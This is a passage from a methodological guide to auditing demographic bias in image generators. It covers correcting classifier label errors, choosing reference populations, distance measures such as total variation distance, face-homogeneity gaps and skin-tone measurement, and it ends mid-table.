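With more groups, the auditor needs to know which label each mislabelled face receives. A confusion matrix records this. In the invented example below, each column shows how the tool labels the faces of one group.

| Tool's label | White faces | Latino faces | Black faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 90% | 30% | 1% |
| Latino | 9% | 65% | 4% |
| Black | 1% | 5% | 95% |

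If the generator draws 80% White, 10% Latino and 10% Black people, the audit will find 75.1%, 14.1% and 10.8%. The audit overstates the Latino share even though the tool misses a third of Latino faces, because the White group is so much larger that more White faces are mislabelled as Latino than Latino faces are missed.

Each observed share is a sum of the true shares, weighted by one row of the table. If **A** is the matrix, **p** the list of true shares and **q** the list of observed shares, then:

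**q** = **A** **p**, so **p** = **A**⁻¹ **q**

Solving the three equations gives 80%, 10% and 10%. Teo and colleagues describe this extension but tested only two-way labels, because they lacked a large enough set of labelled images with more groups.

The solution becomes unstable when the tool labels two groups nearly the same way. Suppose a tool only has to separate Latino from Middle Eastern faces, and gets 55% of each group right. The divisor α₀ + α₁ − 1 is then 0.10, so a one-percentage-point error in the observed share becomes a ten-point error in the corrected share. At 50% the divisor is zero, and the labels contain no information about the groups' shares.

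Human raters recruited by Wei and colleagues called the generated Latino faces Latino and Middle Eastern almost equally often. Merging easily confused groups makes the confusion matrix easier to invert. When Wei and colleagues merged Indian and Latino, two of the five racial groups, the accuracy of FairFace, a widely used classifier of race, gender and age, rose from 78.9% to 87.9% on generated faces.

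### How accurate the tools are

Several audits from 2026 tested their labelling tools on generated images. Wei and colleagues used 40,000 faces from their eight generators. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön, 2026) compared three tools on 1,832 faces cropped from group scenes. Both studies treated the gender and race they had requested as the correct label. Luo and colleagues instead had ten annotators label 1,000 images, and in Gupta and Brown's audit one of the two authors checked 50.

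| Study | Tool | Source of the correct label | Gender accuracy | Race accuracy, four groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | FairFace | Prompt | 99.2% | 87.9% |
| Wei and colleagues | DeepFace | Prompt | 81.3% | 80.2% |
| Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön | FairFace | Prompt | 99.7% | 95.7% |
| Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön | CLIP | Prompt | 99.9% | 95.3% |
| Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön | DeepFace | Prompt | 92.7% | 87.7% |
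| Luo and colleagues | CLIP | Ten annotators | 87.2% | 71.4% |
| Luo and colleagues | InternVL, fine-tuned | Ten annotators | 100% | 98.6% |
| Gupta and Brown | DeepFace | One author | 96% | not tested |

A labelling tool's accuracy can vary widely between studies. CLIP's accuracy on race was 95.3% in one study and 71.4% in another, although both used nearly the same four groups. The studies used different generators, different sources for the correct labels and possibly different versions of CLIP, and one used cropped faces. DeepFace's accuracy on gender ranged from 81.3% to 96%. An auditor who copies an accuracy figure from another paper may therefore correct their results by the wrong amount.

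The correction formula requires the tool's error rate for each group, so overall accuracy isn't enough. Gupta and Brown's check also covered only 50 images. The tool and the reviewer agreed on 48 of them, which is compatible with a true error rate from about 0.5% to 14%. Gupta and Brown acknowledge the small sample and the lack of a second reviewer.

Luo and colleagues got the best results by training InternVL, a vision-language model, on labelled photographs from the FairFace collection. They write that it surpassed human consensus in ambiguous cases. Their test couldn't show this, because they treated the annotators' labels as correct and counted any disagreement as the model's error.

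One reason for choosing a vision-language model is that older classifiers may label someone in the background instead of the main subject. But a model that processes the whole picture may rely on the clothes or the setting, for instance by labelling someone in a hard hat as a man. That would make a generator's images look more stereotyped than they are. Testing the tool separately on different occupations would reveal the problem.

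Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön offer the high agreement between their three tools as further evidence. The agreement score was 0.94 for both race and gender, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. This rules out many random mistakes, but tools trained on similar photographs can make the same mistakes.

### When people disagree

Mucher and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, the Google model that labelled race in their audit, with two members of the research team. All three labelled the same 300 randomly chosen images. The study measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

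kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Gemini agreed with the two people a little less (average kappa 0.715) than they agreed with each other (0.786). Agreement among all three was much lower for the Hispanic category, at 0.463 on a related measure. In 59% of the disagreements about that category, the other label was White, and in 33% it was Asian.

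Gemini was more likely than the reviewers to label a face Hispanic rather than White, so the audit probably overstates the share of Hispanic faces and understates the share of White ones. This error could account for a finding that a generator draws too many Hispanic people, but not for a finding that it draws too many White people.

To correct the shares, the auditor needs the confusion matrix behind kappa, because kappa alone doesn't show which labels were confused. A generated face has no true race, so the matrix measures only the tool's disagreement with particular observers. The auditor can build a matrix for each observer, correct the shares with each one and publish the range. If the corrected Hispanic share is 8% by one observer's labels and 15% by another's, the audit should report both figures.

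### Error rates from photographs

Labelling generated faces by hand takes time, so an auditor may prefer to use error rates from photographs of real people. For gender, Teo and colleagues found that the rates from celebrity photographs were close to those from generated faces, and that using the generated-face rates instead usually improved the correction only slightly.

Wei and colleagues' tool for rating attractiveness shows why we shouldn't assume that this always works. It combined four classifiers and labelled each face low, medium or high. It mislabelled 22.7% of women and 9.3% of men in AHEAD, a set of 924 images that 2,700 people had rated. The test seems to have included images the classifiers were trained on, so they may make more mistakes on new faces.

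The direction of the tool's mistakes matters as well as their number. People rated 25.1% of the women's images and 3.5% of the men's as high in attractiveness. The tool gave that label to 36.8% of the women's images and 3.9% of the men's, which widened the gap from about 22 percentage points to 33. An auditor who used the tool to compare generated women and men would see a difference that came partly from the tool.

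The error rates from AHEAD can't be correct for the generated faces. In AHEAD, the tool labelled 8.9% of medium-rated men and 13.6% of medium-rated women as low. On faces from neutral prompts, it labelled 3.4% as low and 16.0% as high. If the AHEAD rates held, at most 38% of those faces could be medium, and nearly all the rest would have to be high, far more than the 16.0% the tool found. Before using error rates from photographs, an auditor should do the same calculation to check that those rates could have produced the observed shares.

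### When the prompt supplies the correct label

An auditor can validate the labelling tool on many images with little effort by treating each prompt as the correct label. For example, the auditor generates an image from the prompt "a young Asian woman", runs the tool on it and counts any different label as an error by the tool. But the tests of adherence errors showed that the generator does not always draw what the prompt describes, so this method can count the generator's errors as the tool's.

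Suppose a generator follows the requested gender 95% of the time and the tool is 97% accurate for both genders. The tool's label will match the prompt in 0.95 × 0.97 + 0.05 × 0.03, or 92.3%, of cases. An auditor who took 92.3% as the tool's accuracy would overcorrect the main results.

The opposite error is also possible, because a generator may exaggerate a group's typical features when a prompt names it, making those faces easier to label than faces from neutral prompts. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön also kept only images in which a face detector found exactly the requested number of people. This avoided mismatched labels, but it probably removed crowded scenes and hidden faces, which are harder to label.

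An auditor who uses the prompt to test the tool, and then uses the tool to test whether the generator follows prompts, is reasoning in a circle. When the tool's labels often disagree with the prompts, either the tool or the generator could be at fault. Wei and colleagues noticed that some generators' "Indian" faces looked Latino, and concluded that many apparent errors came from ambiguous images. Their human raters also labelled "Middle Eastern" faces as Indian more often than as Middle Eastern. This supports their explanation, but it also means the prompt was a poor source of correct labels for these groups.

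The auditor can avoid circular reasoning by having several people label a random sample of the audit's own images, drawn from many prompts, without showing them the prompts or the tool's labels.

### Gaps too large to be the tool's fault

Auditors often argue that a gap is too large for labelling errors to have produced. They can test this by calculating the most that those errors could change the gap. Wei and colleagues compared each generator's racial shares with the world population using total variation distance (TVD), which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares. Each wrong label moves one image from one group to another, so a tool that mislabels 12% of the images can change the TVD by at most 0.12.

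FairFace mislabelled about 12% of the faces in the four-group validation. For Proteus, the generator furthest from the world population, the measured TVD was 0.81. If the error rate was similar in the audit, the true distance was at least 0.69, so labelling errors could explain only a small part of the measured distance. The closest generators had a TVD of 0.23, so their true distances could be anywhere from 0.11 to 0.35. These ranges are too wide to tell how large those gaps are, or which of two similar generators is closer to the world population.

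Gupta and Brown make the same argument about their finding that 76.4% of images showed men. If the generators had drawn equal numbers of women and men, DeepFace would have had to label at least 53% of the women as men. No validation suggests an error rate close to that. Even at the 81.3% accuracy that Wei and colleagues measured, the true share of men would be about 62% if every mistake were a woman labelled as a man.

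Another of their findings is much less secure. DeepFace labelled 57.6% of the images as men in occupations that have historically employed mostly women. The true split would be even if DeepFace mislabelled only 15% of the women and none of the men. If all its mistakes were women labelled as men, an accuracy of 92.7%, as in the test on group scenes, would mean an error rate for women almost that high. With an accuracy of 81.3%, the true share of men could be as low as 32%.

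Both validations give only DeepFace's overall accuracy, so the mistakes may instead have been men labelled as women, in which case the true share of men would be higher than 57.6%. The 50-image check is also too small to settle this. If those images resembled the full set, only about a quarter showed women, so two mislabelled women would mean an error rate of around 15% for women. Gupta and Brown report a p-value of about 10⁻²² for this finding, but it accounts only for chance variation between images, not for a tool that errs in one direction.

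Another defence against labelling errors is to compare results from the same tool. Wei and colleagues measured how the groups changed when a prompt named an emotion, and expected stable labelling errors to cancel out. They largely do if the error rates stay the same, but the share of requested White faces that FairFace labelled as White varied from 70% for happy faces to 80% for disgusted ones. If 60% of the faces were White for both emotions, the tool would correctly label 42% of all happy faces as White and 48% of all disgusted ones, a 6-point shift with no change in who the generator drew. This error could not fully explain a larger shift, but the auditor should still measure the error rates separately for each kind of prompt.

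### Images the tool cannot label

Sometimes a tool returns no label. Biometric testers call the equivalent problem a failure to extract, which happens when the software can't turn a photograph into a usable vector. They count these failures. The National Physical Laboratory, for example, treated a search with an unreadable photograph as returning no match. Audits of image generators often remove the images that the tool couldn't label instead of counting them.

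Wei and colleagues replaced images that had no detectable face. For neutral prompts, these made up at most 1.8% of any generator's output. For fearful faces, they made up 20.7% of the images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 29.1% of those from Wan2.1. Luo and colleagues query their tool again when it returns "unknown", and discard the image if they still get no label.

The auditor can calculate how much the missing labels could matter. If the tool fails on a share *u* of the images, and a share *w* of the labelled faces are women, then the share of women among all the images lies between:

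(1 − *u*) × *w* and (1 − *u*) × *w* + *u*

Suppose *w* is 40%. With 1.8% of labels missing, the share of women lies between 39% and 41%. With 29.1% missing, it lies between 28% and 57%. If people labelled a sample of the rejected images and found women in 60% of them, the overall share would be about 46%. These ranges assume that the tool's labels are right, so the correction for wrong labels has to come first.

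Some software hides the problem by labelling every image. DeepFace has a setting that makes it stop when it finds no face. With that setting off, it can return a gender for a picture of a welding mask or the back of a head. Gupta and Brown had switched it off, so their report that DeepFace found a face in all 8,100 of their images doesn't prove that every image contained a visible face.

Missing labels also have different causes. In the test by Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön, DeepFace gave no usable race label for 7.5% of faces, and FairFace gave none for 2.5%. The tools had assigned most or all of these faces to groups that the study had no category for, such as Latino or Middle Eastern. An audit should count such faces under "other", because the tool did classify them. It should keep separate counts of images with no person, images with a hidden face, and images with a visible face that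 the tool couldn't classify.

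## Comparing the people generated with a reference population

Once the auditor has corrected the labels, the result for a neutral prompt is a list of shares, such as 20% women and 80% men. The auditor then compares these shares with a reference distribution, and the choice of reference can determine whether the generator is judged biased. Biometric testing doesn't help with this choice, because its ideal is zero errors for every group.

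### One set of images, three verdicts

Suppose 100 images generated from the prompt "a photo of an engineer" show 20 women. Gupta and Brown put women at 16% of US engineers. In an older study that Smith and colleagues cite, women made up 25% of a model's training images of engineers.

| Reference | Women expected in 100 images | Difference | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50 | 30 too few | Far too few women |
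| Training images | 25 | 5 too few | No clear difference |
| US workforce | 16 | 4 too many | No clear difference |

The margin of error is about 8 points, so the generator's true share of women could match either of the last two references. More images would not settle whether it draws too few women or too many. If 1,000 images also showed 20% women, the margin would shrink to 2.5 points, and its share would clearly be too low by one of these references and too high by the other.

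### The case for and against each reference

A target of equal shares requires no outside data and doesn't carry an existing imbalance into new pictures. Many automated audits use this target, though Smith and colleagues complain that it is not well justified. One difficulty is that it depends on how the auditor divides people up. If the categories are White, Black and Asian, Asian people should appear in a third of the images. Splitting Asian into East Asian and South Asian, as Luo and colleagues do, raises their combined target to half.

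Comparing generated people with workforce or census shares shows whether the pictures resemble the people who actually do a job or live in a place, and anyone can check the figures. But a close match isn't always desirable. Mucher and colleagues note that about 5% of American lawyers are Black, and ask whether a generator should reproduce that figure or show a more equal future. In their own audit, the results for "software developer" were fairly close to the census because the generators drew few Black and Hispanic people and the industry employs few. National figures are also a poor guide for users in other countries. Finally, census figures rest on self-description, so if someone labelled photographs of a perfectly representative sample of Americans by appearance, the results would probably still differ somewhat from the census.

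World population shares suit a product with users everywhere and a prompt that names no country or job. No direct statistics on race exist for the whole world, so Wei and colleagues assigned most countries to a single racial group and used census figures for multiracial countries such as the United States and Canada. By their estimate, about 11% of people are White and 17% are Black. The reference has to describe the people who could have been in the picture. For age, a world target would include young children, who don't belong in pictures of engineers. *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models* gives the similar example of a generator asked for an athlete at the 2022 FIFA World Cup, a men's tournament, which should not lose points for drawing no women.

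Luo and colleagues compare the generated people with the world population for general prompts and with the US workforce for occupations. They call these references practical proxies rather than universal fairness targets. Using two references makes their results hard to compare across prompts, because a generator that draws the same racial mix for "a nurse" and "an attractive person" can't match both.

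An auditor can also avoid using an outside reference by comparing two generators. Across Balestri's four neutral wordings, 93.7% of the people drawn by Gemini Flash 2.5 Image were women, compared with 29.4% for GPT Image 1.5. These shares are 64 points apart, so at least one generator must miss any given target share of women by 32 points or more. The pooled figure of 61.5% women looks like a mild imbalance, but it is about 32 points from each generator's own share.

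Comparing two generators with each other doesn't reveal a skew they share. About 96% of the people in each set looked White, so the comparison shows almost no racial skew. Gemini generated no Black or Asian people in 1,600 images, which is underrepresentation relative to any reference population that includes more than a tiny share of them.

### Training data and the amplification debate

Researchers use "amplification" for two different comparisons. Smith and colleagues use it for a shift away from the shares in the training data, as when women made up a smaller share of the engineers the older model drew than of those in its training images. Gupta and Brown's "amplification gap" is the difference between the shares in the generated images and US workforce figures, so it can't show whether the model exaggerated patterns in its training data.

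Each group's share of the training images can help a developer tell whether a skew came from the images or from the model. These shares are a poor fairness target, because a generator could perfectly match a very skewed collection. Outsiders also can't use them for a product whose training images are secret.

Even with access to the training images, an auditor has to compare each prompt with images that have similar captions. Suppose that 250 of 1,000 training images of engineers show women. The captions say "female engineer" for 170 of the women and "male engineer" for 30 of the men. That leaves 800 images with the plain caption "engineer", of which 80, or 10%, show women. If a generator produces 10% women for the prompt "engineer", it has amplified the skew compared with all 1,000 images, where 25% show women, but it has matched the images with the plain caption. If the generator is reproducing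 the skew in the plain-caption images, changing how people write captions might help more than changing the model.

### Why measures for error rates don't work on shares

In the British police test, raising the threshold to 0.90 removed false positives for every group. Groups' shares of the people generated cannot all fall at once, because they always add up to 100%. If the share of Asian people rises, the share of at least one other group must fall. With only two categories, "too few women" and "too many men" are the same finding, so reporting them as two problems counts it twice.

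Among the biometric summary measures, the worst-to-best ratio is 1 and the Gini coefficient is 0 only when every group has the same value. That target makes sense for error rates, but applying these measures directly to shares implicitly makes equal shares the reference. A generator that exactly matched a reference of 60% White, 19% Hispanic, 12% Black, 6% Asian and 3% other (roughly the US population) would have a highest-to-lowest ratio of 20.

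Dividing each group's share by its reference share avoids this, but the ratios vary widely by chance for rare groups. If a group makes up 1% of the reference, a generator that matches the reference exactly will produce nobody from that group in 37% of batches of 100 images, giving a ratio of 0. In another 8% of batches it will produce three or more, and the group will seem overrepresented at least threefold.

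Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Wei and colleagues report alongside other measures, has a related problem. It adds up logarithms of ratios, so a group that almost never appears can dominate the result. For prompts that asked for a disgusted person, the change in the people drawn was 15.57 for the generator SANA and 3.55 for another, Proteus. But Proteus changed more than SANA on Jensen–Shannon divergence, a similar measure that can't exceed 1, with scores of 0.74 and 0.54.

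Luo and colleagues' score has the opposite fault of making large gaps look small. It rescales cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers, so that 1 is a perfect match. Because shares are never negative, the score can't fall below 0.5. A generator that drew only men for a job in which half the workers are women would score 0.85.

### Total variation distance

Total variation distance (TVD) is easier to interpret. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares, and it runs from 0 to 1. Suppose that 100 images show 75 White, 7 Hispanic, 10 Black and 7 Asian people and 1 other person. These shares differ from the US-like reference above by 15, 12, 2, 1 and 2 percentage points, which add up to 32, so the TVD is 0.16. To match the reference, 16 of the 100 images would have to show someone from a different group. TVD halves the sum because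 each of those images counts twice, once as a surplus in one group and once as a shortage in another.

Total variation distance (TVD) doesn't show which groups are overrepresented or underrepresented, and it changes little when a small group is missing. Leaving out a group that makes up 3% of the reference population adds at most 0.03 to the TVD. An auditor should therefore publish each group's count alongside the TVD.

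Small samples also inflate it. TVD can't be negative, so when a generator matches the reference exactly, chance can only raise the score. Han, Jiao and Weissman (2014), in *Minimax Estimation of Discrete Distributions under ℓ₁ Loss*, give the worst case of this effect for large samples. They use the sum of the differences without halving it, so for *k* groups and *n* independent images, the equivalent for TVD is:

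largest average TVD from chance alone ≈ ½ × √[2(*k* − 1) ÷ (π*n*)]

With five groups and 100 images, this gives 0.08. The worst case is a reference with equal shares, as *Discrete Distribution Estimation under Local Privacy* (2016) explains. For any other set of reference shares *pᵢ*, the average is approximately:

the sum over all groups of √[*pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)] ÷ √(2π*n*)

With 100 images, a generator that matched the US-like reference perfectly would still have an average TVD of about 0.06 (1.62 ÷ 25.1), and roughly one batch in 20 would score above 0.11. Using 400 images would halve the average to about 0.03.

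Averaging the scores from many prompts doesn't help, because chance raises the score for every prompt. Pooling the images and calculating one TVD does help, but *n* must then be the equivalent number of independent images. By the earlier calculation, 5,000 images from 50 prompts may be equivalent to only 163 independent images.

Large scores contain little of this bias, because chance moves the score down about as often as up when a generator is far from the reference. Subtracting 0.06 from every score would therefore be a mistake too. A better check is to simulate drawing 100 people from the reference a few thousand times, calculate the TVD each time, and see how often chance alone produces a score as high as the generator's.

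### Names, jobs and places

Mucher and colleagues averaged the TVD from US census data over each kind of prompt.

| Generator | Places | Occupations | Surnames | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux Schnell | 0.299 | 0.330 | 0.302 | 0.310 |
| Imagen 4 Fast | 0.325 | 0.313 | 0.299 | 0.312 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 0.412 | 0.420 | 0.523 | 0.452 |

These distances are far too large to come from small samples alone, and the confusion over Hispanic faces can't explain all of them. But the averages describe this list of prompts, not ordinary use. Mucher and colleagues chose the occupations, surnames and places with the highest representation of each racial group, so their prompts are more varied than what most users would type.

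The generators erred in different directions, which the TVD doesn't show. Flux Schnell and Imagen drew too many White people compared with the census, while Stable Diffusion drew too few and often drew more Asian people. Mucher and colleagues remark that Stable Diffusion's results look more like the world population. Stable Diffusion came last in this table but might therefore have done best against a world reference.

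All three generators drew too few Black people compared with the census. Imagen had the largest shortfall, with 172 Black people in 15,000 images, and it drew too few for every prompt where the census share of Black people was above 5%. By contrast, surnames with a clear national origin, such as Schmidt, Chen and Kim, gave a TVD below 0.1 for every generator.

Mucher and colleagues decline to call the census the right answer, partly because of US law. In a 2023 case about university admissions, the Supreme Court called racial balancing, or adjusting a group's share to mirror the population, "patently unconstitutional". The researchers add that a public body that required AI companies to meet demographic targets might be compelling speech, by making them express a message they otherwise would not. Courts allow this only when a rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest.

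They argue that an audit is legally safer if it only reports each demographic group's share of the people generated, because it then resembles a factual disclosure of how a system works. They cite a Texas case in which a court declined to block disclosures about algorithms, and a California case in which a court ruled against a law requiring companies to assess whether their content might harm children.

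The compelled-speech argument is the stronger of the two, because the admissions case concerned real applicants competing for places, and nobody loses a place when a generator changes whom it depicts as a lawyer. Neither argument stops a company from choosing a target for its own product, and neither applies outside the United States. In practice, measuring generators against the census could also become a requirement to match it, for example if a school district bought only generators with a low TVD from the census.

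### Four generations of Stable Diffusion

Gupta and Brown's figure of 76.4% men comes from 8,000 images, 2,000 from each of four versions of Stable Diffusion. They compared the results with equal shares and with the US workforce.

| Version, oldest first | Men | Average distance from 50% men, in points | Average shortfall of women against the workforce, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.0% | 28.9 | 27.1 |
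| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 77.3% | 31.5 | 27.6 |
| SDXL | 81.0% | 32.5 | 31.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 70.1% | 29.1 | 20.4 |

Whether the title claim of *Newer Is Not Fairer* holds depends on the reference. The newest version is no closer to equal shares than the oldest, but it is about 7 points closer to the workforce. In occupations that have historically employed mostly women, the share of men fell from about 60% in the oldest version to 45% in the newest. Several of these occupations changed from mostly men to mostly women, which brings them closer to the workforce but not necessarily closer to 50%.

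The choice of reference can reverse the direction of the error, as it does for nurses. Women make up 87% of American nurses. The oldest version drew 65% women, which is 15 points too many by equal shares and 22 too few by the workforce. The newest drew 58%, which is closer to equal shares but further from the workforce. With 100 images from each version, the difference between the two versions could be due to chance, but the oldest version's gaps from both references are too large for that. For construction workers, of whom 4% are women, all four versions drew between 0% and 3% women, which nearly matches the workforce but is almost as far from equal shares as possible.

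Only the results for separate occupations add information beyond the share of men. The workforce figures for the 20 occupations average 50.4% women, so the average shortfall in the last column is almost exactly the share of men minus 50. The paper's summary that women fall short by 20 to 46 points "on average" also mixes two averages. The range across all occupations is 20 to 31 points, and the 46 applies only to SDXL and the historically female occupations.

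The remaining 100 of the study's 8,100 images came from OpenAI's GPT-image-1, with 20 for each of five occupations. The paper reports 68.5% men, which is impossible for 100 images that each receive one label. The results for the five occupations average 70% men, compared with about 84% for the Stable Diffusion versions. Gupta and Brown treat this comparison as exploratory because it used few images and only one wording.

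### How an emotion changes who appears

Wei and colleagues compared the people drawn by eight generators with the world population, with the populations of the regions where the developers work, and with each generator's own results for a neutral prompt. Some findings depended on the reference used. Three generators drew more than 80% White people, far above the estimated 11% of the world population, but the excess in some Western models was smaller when compared with the United States and Europe. Hunyuan, a Chinese model, drew about 90% Asian people, which is far above their share of the world population but close to their share of China's. All eight generators drew too many people aged 20 to 39 by either population reference, and six drew them in more than 80% of images.

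Comparing the results with those from the neutral prompt requires no population statistics and shows how much naming an emotion changes the people drawn. The TVD, averaged over the eight generators and over gender, race and age, ranged from 0.17 for happy to 0.48 for angry.

Adding "angry" to the prompt cut the share of people aged 20 to 39 from 80% to 40% and raised the share aged 40 to 59 from 8% to 54%. With "disgusted", the White share rose from 49% to 81% and the Asian share fell from 26% to 2%. The share of men rose from about 58% with neutral prompts to 74% with sad ones. Studies find that people associate sadness more with women, so the generators weren't simply copying that stereotype. Wei and colleagues suggest that the models associate negative emotions in general with older White men.

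A generator's own neutral results are a poor reference for judging which groups are missing. SANA generated no Black people for the neutral prompt, so adding an emotion could not reduce their share. A generator that produced only young White men for every emotion would get a perfect score of 0.

Separate shares for gender, race and age can also miss an underrepresented combination. If the three attributes were unrelated, the separate shares would imply about 23 young Black women in 1,000 Stable Diffusion 3 images, but there were only 6. Wei and colleagues report the same problem for FLUX and Qwen, but the evidence is weak. The counts were 19 against an expected 25 for FLUX and 17 against an expected 21 for Qwen, and chance could easily produce these differences.

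The choice of reference also affects whether a group appears overrepresented. Young Black women made up 6.4% of the people Wan2.1 generated, above the paper's world estimate of 5.3%, and the paper presents this as a sign that balanced results are possible. But multiplying Wan2.1's own shares of young people, women and Black people gives 9.3%. The world estimate is also too low, because it multiplies three separate shares as if every racial group had the same mix of ages, although the population of sub-Saharan Africa is much younger than average. The true figure may be above 6.4%.

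### Publishing several references

Critics can fairly say that any target is political. Using equal shares favours change, using workforce shares favours the status quo, and using a world reference favours some users' expectations over others'. The best reply is to publish the results against several references and let the people using the results choose between them. Mucher and colleagues similarly argue that an audit should make the choice visible without making it for the institution. They suggest that one school district might want pictures that match its own community's shares, while another might want pictures that show groups more equally than the job market does.

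*Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) shows that a generator can also let the user choose the target, which can be equal shares, the population of a region or the world, or a custom set of shares. A language model then turns "a doctor" into separate prompts, such as doctors with light, medium and dark skin, so that the images together meet that target. If the user asks the system to ignore population statistics, it uses equal shares by default, which the user can change.

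An auditor has to decide which groups to count and which references to present first. If the auditor publishes the counts for every prompt, with the source and year of each reference, readers can calculate how far the results are from a reference the auditor left out. The auditor can also separate findings that hold under every reference, such as the shortage of older people in Wei and colleagues' audit, from those that depend on the choice of reference.

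A buyer who needs a single verdict still has to pick one reference population, and should do so before seeing the results. A vendor with several to choose from can often find one that its product matches.

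## Measuring sameness, skin tone and associations

A generator can match its reference distribution exactly and still give everyone in one group nearly the same face. It can also draw a group's skin much darker than other generators do, or make a car pink when the prompt says the car is for women. The auditor has to compare images with one another to find these patterns, because no single image is wrong and counting the people in each group doesn't reveal them.

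### How alike the faces are

Researchers call the vector that a neural network makes from an image an embedding. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point the same way and near 0 if they are unrelated. Mucher and colleagues used it to calculate a homogeneity gap for each racial group in their audit:

homogeneity gap = mean similarity of pairs within the group − mean similarity of pairs from different groups

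If pairs of Black faces have an average similarity of 0.25 and pairs from different groups average 0.14, the gap is 0.11.

They calculated each gap with two embeddings. CLIP embedded the whole image, including clothes, background and style, while a model from InsightFace embedded only the face. *Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), which used the same InsightFace model, describes it as an ArcFace face recognition model. The model is trained to place pictures of one person close together and pictures of different people far apart, so a high average similarity means the generated faces are converging on one identity.

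In all three generators, Black faces resembled each other more than the faces of any other group did. The effect was strongest in Flux Schnell, with a face gap of 0.110. For Asian people, the whole-image gap was larger than the face gap (0.106 versus 0.083 in Imagen). Mucher and colleagues infer that the style of these pictures was more uniform than the faces, but this doesn't follow, because the two embeddings have different scales. Dividing each gap by the spread of its embedding's scores on real photographs would make the gaps easier to compare.

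The gap for a single prompt also depends on the demographics of the people in the images. Imagen's highest gaps included those for the surnames Nguyen (0.239) and Kim (0.237). Most Americans named Kim are Asian, so a generator that matches the census will draw mostly Asian faces for that prompt. These faces will resemble each other more than they resemble faces from the other prompts, so a high gap can be a sign that the generator is accurate.

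Mucher and colleagues sorted Imagen's faces by skin lightness and found an average similarity of 0.405 in the darkest band, compared with 0.183 in the next. But the darkest band held only 40 images. Each image appears in 39 of the band's 780 pairs, so a few near-duplicates could raise the average considerably. A confidence interval for this average should come from resampling images or whole prompts, not pairs.

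The two bands also contain different mixtures of people. Most of the darkest faces were labeled "Black", while lighter bands mixed several racial groups. Suppose pairs of faces from the same group have an average similarity of 0.30 and pairs from different groups 0.10. A band with one group would average 0.30, and a band with four equal groups would average 0.15, even if the generator varied every group's faces equally. Comparing only pairs of the same apparent race, gender and age would remove this effect, much as biometric testers pair strangers from the same demographic group.

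### Real faces that also look alike to the software

Even with matched pairs, the embedding can make one group look more uniform. In *DenseFace*, Bultygov, Seliutin and colleagues (2026) tested four face recognition models on photographs of real people. They set each model's threshold so that one in 1,000 pairs of different White people falsely matched. At those thresholds, the false match rate was 6.7 to 8.8 times as high for African faces, 4.8 to 7.7 times as high for Asian faces and 5.4 to 6.0 times as high for Indian faces.

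Bultygov and colleagues trace this to how close together the embeddings place different people. Photographs of the same person clustered about equally tightly in every racial group, but different people lay closer together if they were women or were not White. NIST attributes unequal false match rates to this displacement of scores between groups. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) shows a similar shift for ArcFace, which gave pairs of different women higher similarity scores than pairs of different men in all three racial groups studied.

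A homogeneity gap uses the same kind of score, so an auditor who ran real photographs through the software could find that Black people are "more homogeneous" than White people, even though no generator was involved. Mucher and colleagues recognise that racial groups may cluster because of shared physical features, so they compare the groups' gaps with each other. That comparison would work only if the embedding clustered every group equally.

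The remedy is to measure the same gap on real photographs and subtract it:

calibrated gap = gap among generated faces − gap among real faces, with the same embedding

Suppose the generated faces have a gap of 0.11 for Black people and 0.06 for White people, and real photographs have gaps of 0.09 and 0.02. Subtracting the real gaps from the generated ones gives calibrated gaps of 0.02 for Black people and 0.04 for White people. The generator has made both groups too uniform, and White people more so, even though the raw gap is larger for Black people. Mucher and colleagues report no such baseline, so it is unknown how much of their 0.110 comes from the generator.

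The baseline needs one photograph per person, because two photographs of the same person would form a mated pair and raise the average similarity. The photographs should have the same mix of genders and ages as the generated images, and a similar style. If the generated faces all look straight ahead and the real ones don't, the real faces will seem more varied for that reason alone.

The comparison groups have to match too. Wei and colleagues found that White, Black and Asian faces were well separated in FairFace's embedding, while Latino, Middle Eastern and Indian faces largely overlapped. Comparing Latino faces with Indian ones will therefore give a smaller gap than comparing the same Latino faces with Black ones.

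The test is worth repeating with a second embedding, because the choice of embedding can change the result. When *SIG* (2024) compared the same synthetic faces using two embeddings, the Indian group scored as the most alike with ArcFace, and the African group did with GhostFaceNet.

Without real photographs, an auditor can still test whether some of the similarity between faces comes from the generator, by changing the generator and keeping the embedding. AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024), in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, generated 1,000 images per racial group with SDXL. Middle Eastern faces were the most alike, with an average similarity of 0.61, which fell to 0.41 after further training on varied photographs. The embedding was the same both times, so it can't explain the fall. If the new faces still looked Middle Eastern, about 0.20 of the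 original similarity must have come from how SDXL produced them. SDXL could therefore have produced more varied faces, but showing that it treated Middle Eastern people worse than White people would require a baseline of real photographs.

A calibrated gap is evidence that a generator's faces vary less within a group than real faces do, but it doesn't identify which feature is too uniform or show that anyone is worse off. AlDahoul and colleagues investigated both. They noticed that SDXL gave nearly all Middle Eastern men beards. They then showed people six pictures of Middle Eastern men and asked what percentage of Middle Eastern men have beards. Compared with people who saw no pictures, those who saw only bearded men gave more stereotyped answers, and those who saw varied faces gave less stereotyped ones. This is evidence that the pictures affected viewers, though they were tested only on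 an estimate made immediately afterwards.

### How dark the skin looks

Two groups of images can have the same racial label and very different skin colours. *Beyond Skin Tone* (2023) proposes measuring apparent skin colour with two CIELAB values, lightness (*L\**) and hue angle (higher for yellower skin). In *Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion's Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones*, Wilson, Ghosh and Caliskan (2025) applied these measures to 50 images per prompt, using prompts that named 93 stigmatised identities, including ethnicities, illnesses and poverty. Mucher and colleagues followed their method.

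| Generator | Images included | Average *L\** |
|---|---|---|
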